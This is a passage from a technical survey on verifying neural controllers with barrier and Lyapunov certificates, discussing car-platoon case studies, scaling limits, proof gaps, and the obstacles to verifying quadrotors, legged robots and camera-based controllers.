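To see why the signs matter, suppose all agents start with Bⱼ ≤ 0 and agent i is the first to reach Bᵢ = 0. Its own term in the sum is then zero and every other term is at most zero, so Bᵢ cannot be rising. If μᵢⱼ were −1 and a neighbour had Bⱼ = −1, the inequality would allow Bᵢ to rise at a rate of 1 and become positive. Zhou and colleagues handle the case where several functions reach zero together by comparing the system with a linear one that has the same weights.

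Positive weights don't make the safety condition easier to satisfy while every agent is safe. In that case each Bⱼ is at most zero, so a positive μᵢⱼ lowers the permitted rate. The weights do help with convergence, for which each agent has its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ satisfying

V̇ᵢ ≤ Σⱼ λᵢⱼVⱼ.

A positive λᵢⱼ lets Vᵢ rise temporarily while a neighbour is far from its goal. The weights must also form a Hurwitz matrix, one whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts, so that some positively weighted sum of the Vᵢ falls exponentially. For two agents with V̇₁ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and V̇₂ ≤ V₁ − 2V₂, adding the inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at least as fast as e^(−t).

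Checking each agent's condition separately can require far fewer cells than one global check. Suppose six agents have 12 state variables in total, but each agent's condition involves only six of them. With ten cells per axis, the six local checks need six million cells in total, while the global check needs a trillion.

In Zhou and colleagues' platoon, each following car has two state variables, its speed and the gap to the car ahead. Training the controllers and certificates together and verifying them with Marabou took 2,223 seconds on average for three cars and 7,207 seconds for six cars, which have 12 state variables. With 30 and 300 cars, the program did not finish within the time limit.

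They also report a result for 300 cars, obtained in 2,223 seconds by reusing the controllers and certificates from the three-car platoon. Their theorem does not support this step, though it would cover a transfer from 300 cars to three. It requires a map that sends each agent of the new system to a different agent of the verified one, so the new system cannot have more agents than the verified one.

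A Lyapunov proof that works for a short line of cars can fail for a longer one. Suppose each car satisfies V̇ᵢ ≤ −Vᵢ + 0.6Vᵢ₋₁ + 0.6Vᵢ₊₁, with the missing terms left out at the two ends. For three cars, the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is −0.15, and the proof works. For five, it is +0.04, and the proof fails even though every car satisfies the same local inequality. The barrier condition does not have this problem, because adding agents cannot make a non-negative weight negative. Safety could therefore carry over to a longer platoon if the local checks included every arrangement of neighbours that occurs in it.

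*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) proves a stability result for growing networks. When a part is added to a verified network, the combined network is also verified if the new part passes its own check and the couplings between the two are accounted for. For safety, *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) adds the parts' local functions together. In a monotone system, their sum is a barrier certificate for the whole system if a single matrix condition linking the parts holds.

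The six-car proof also has a gap. Zhou and colleagues verify a neural approximation of the dynamics and add a margin for its error, but they measure the error only at grid points, and it may be larger between them. They could have avoided this in the platoon, where the true equations are linear and a verifier for piecewise linear networks can use them directly. Another gap arises when a neighbour moves out of sensing range. A constant then replaces the neighbour's state and Bᵢ may jump, but the proof assumes Bᵢ changes smoothly.

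### The largest systems so far

As of late 2026, the six-car platoon, with 12 state variables, appears to be the largest system for which researchers have trained neural controllers and barrier functions together and checked the conditions directly. The reinforcement learning method of Zhao, Ren and colleagues also reached 12. The platoon's dynamics are simple, and its proof depends on the local structure. Two single machines with a full joint proof are smaller. Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft has four state variables and 40 hidden neurons in each controller, and the XV-15 aircraft has three state variables and 64 hidden neurons.

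Larger controllers have been certified when they were fixed in advance. *Training with Hard Constraints* certified a pendulum controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the pendulum has only two state variables. Work on other kinds of proof has similar limits. The Lyapunov benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team proposed for *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a planar quadrotor and replaces its true dynamics with a small ReLU network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) sets harder problems, including attitude control with six state variables and a 192-neuron controller, and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The attitude task requires safety only over a fixed period, so a method can address it by computing reachable sets.

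Researchers can train barrier functions for larger systems if they rely on samples. *VertexCBF* (2026) trains a neural control barrier function for a quadrotor with 13 state variables on a million samples. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) checked a barrier for a quadrotor at about 440,000 points and found 55 where it put the state on the wrong side. With only the barrier and its safety filter, five of 576 runs ended in a collision, by at most 6.6 centimetres. An additional check and an emergency brake prevented all the collisions, but neither had a certificate.

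Legged robots are much further from being verified. A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 18 degrees of freedom, six for the body and 12 for the joints, which makes 36 state variables once velocities are included, three times as many as the platoon. Cutting each axis in half once would produce 69 billion cells, about 200,000 times as many as in the five-variable run above. Learned walking controllers also commonly have several hundred neurons, and the robot's velocity changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground, so the continuous-time theorem does not apply without changes. A proof would have to exploit some structure in the system, as the platoon proof does, because computing bounds faster cannot by itself make up for that many cells.

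When a controller uses a camera, the main obstacle may be bounding the camera's images rather than the number of state variables. A car following a line has only two state variables, however many pixels its camera records. But the closed loop includes the step from the car's position to the image, which depends on the scene, the lighting and the lens. The verifier needs guaranteed bounds on every image the camera could produce from a cell of states, and there is usually no formula for computing them.
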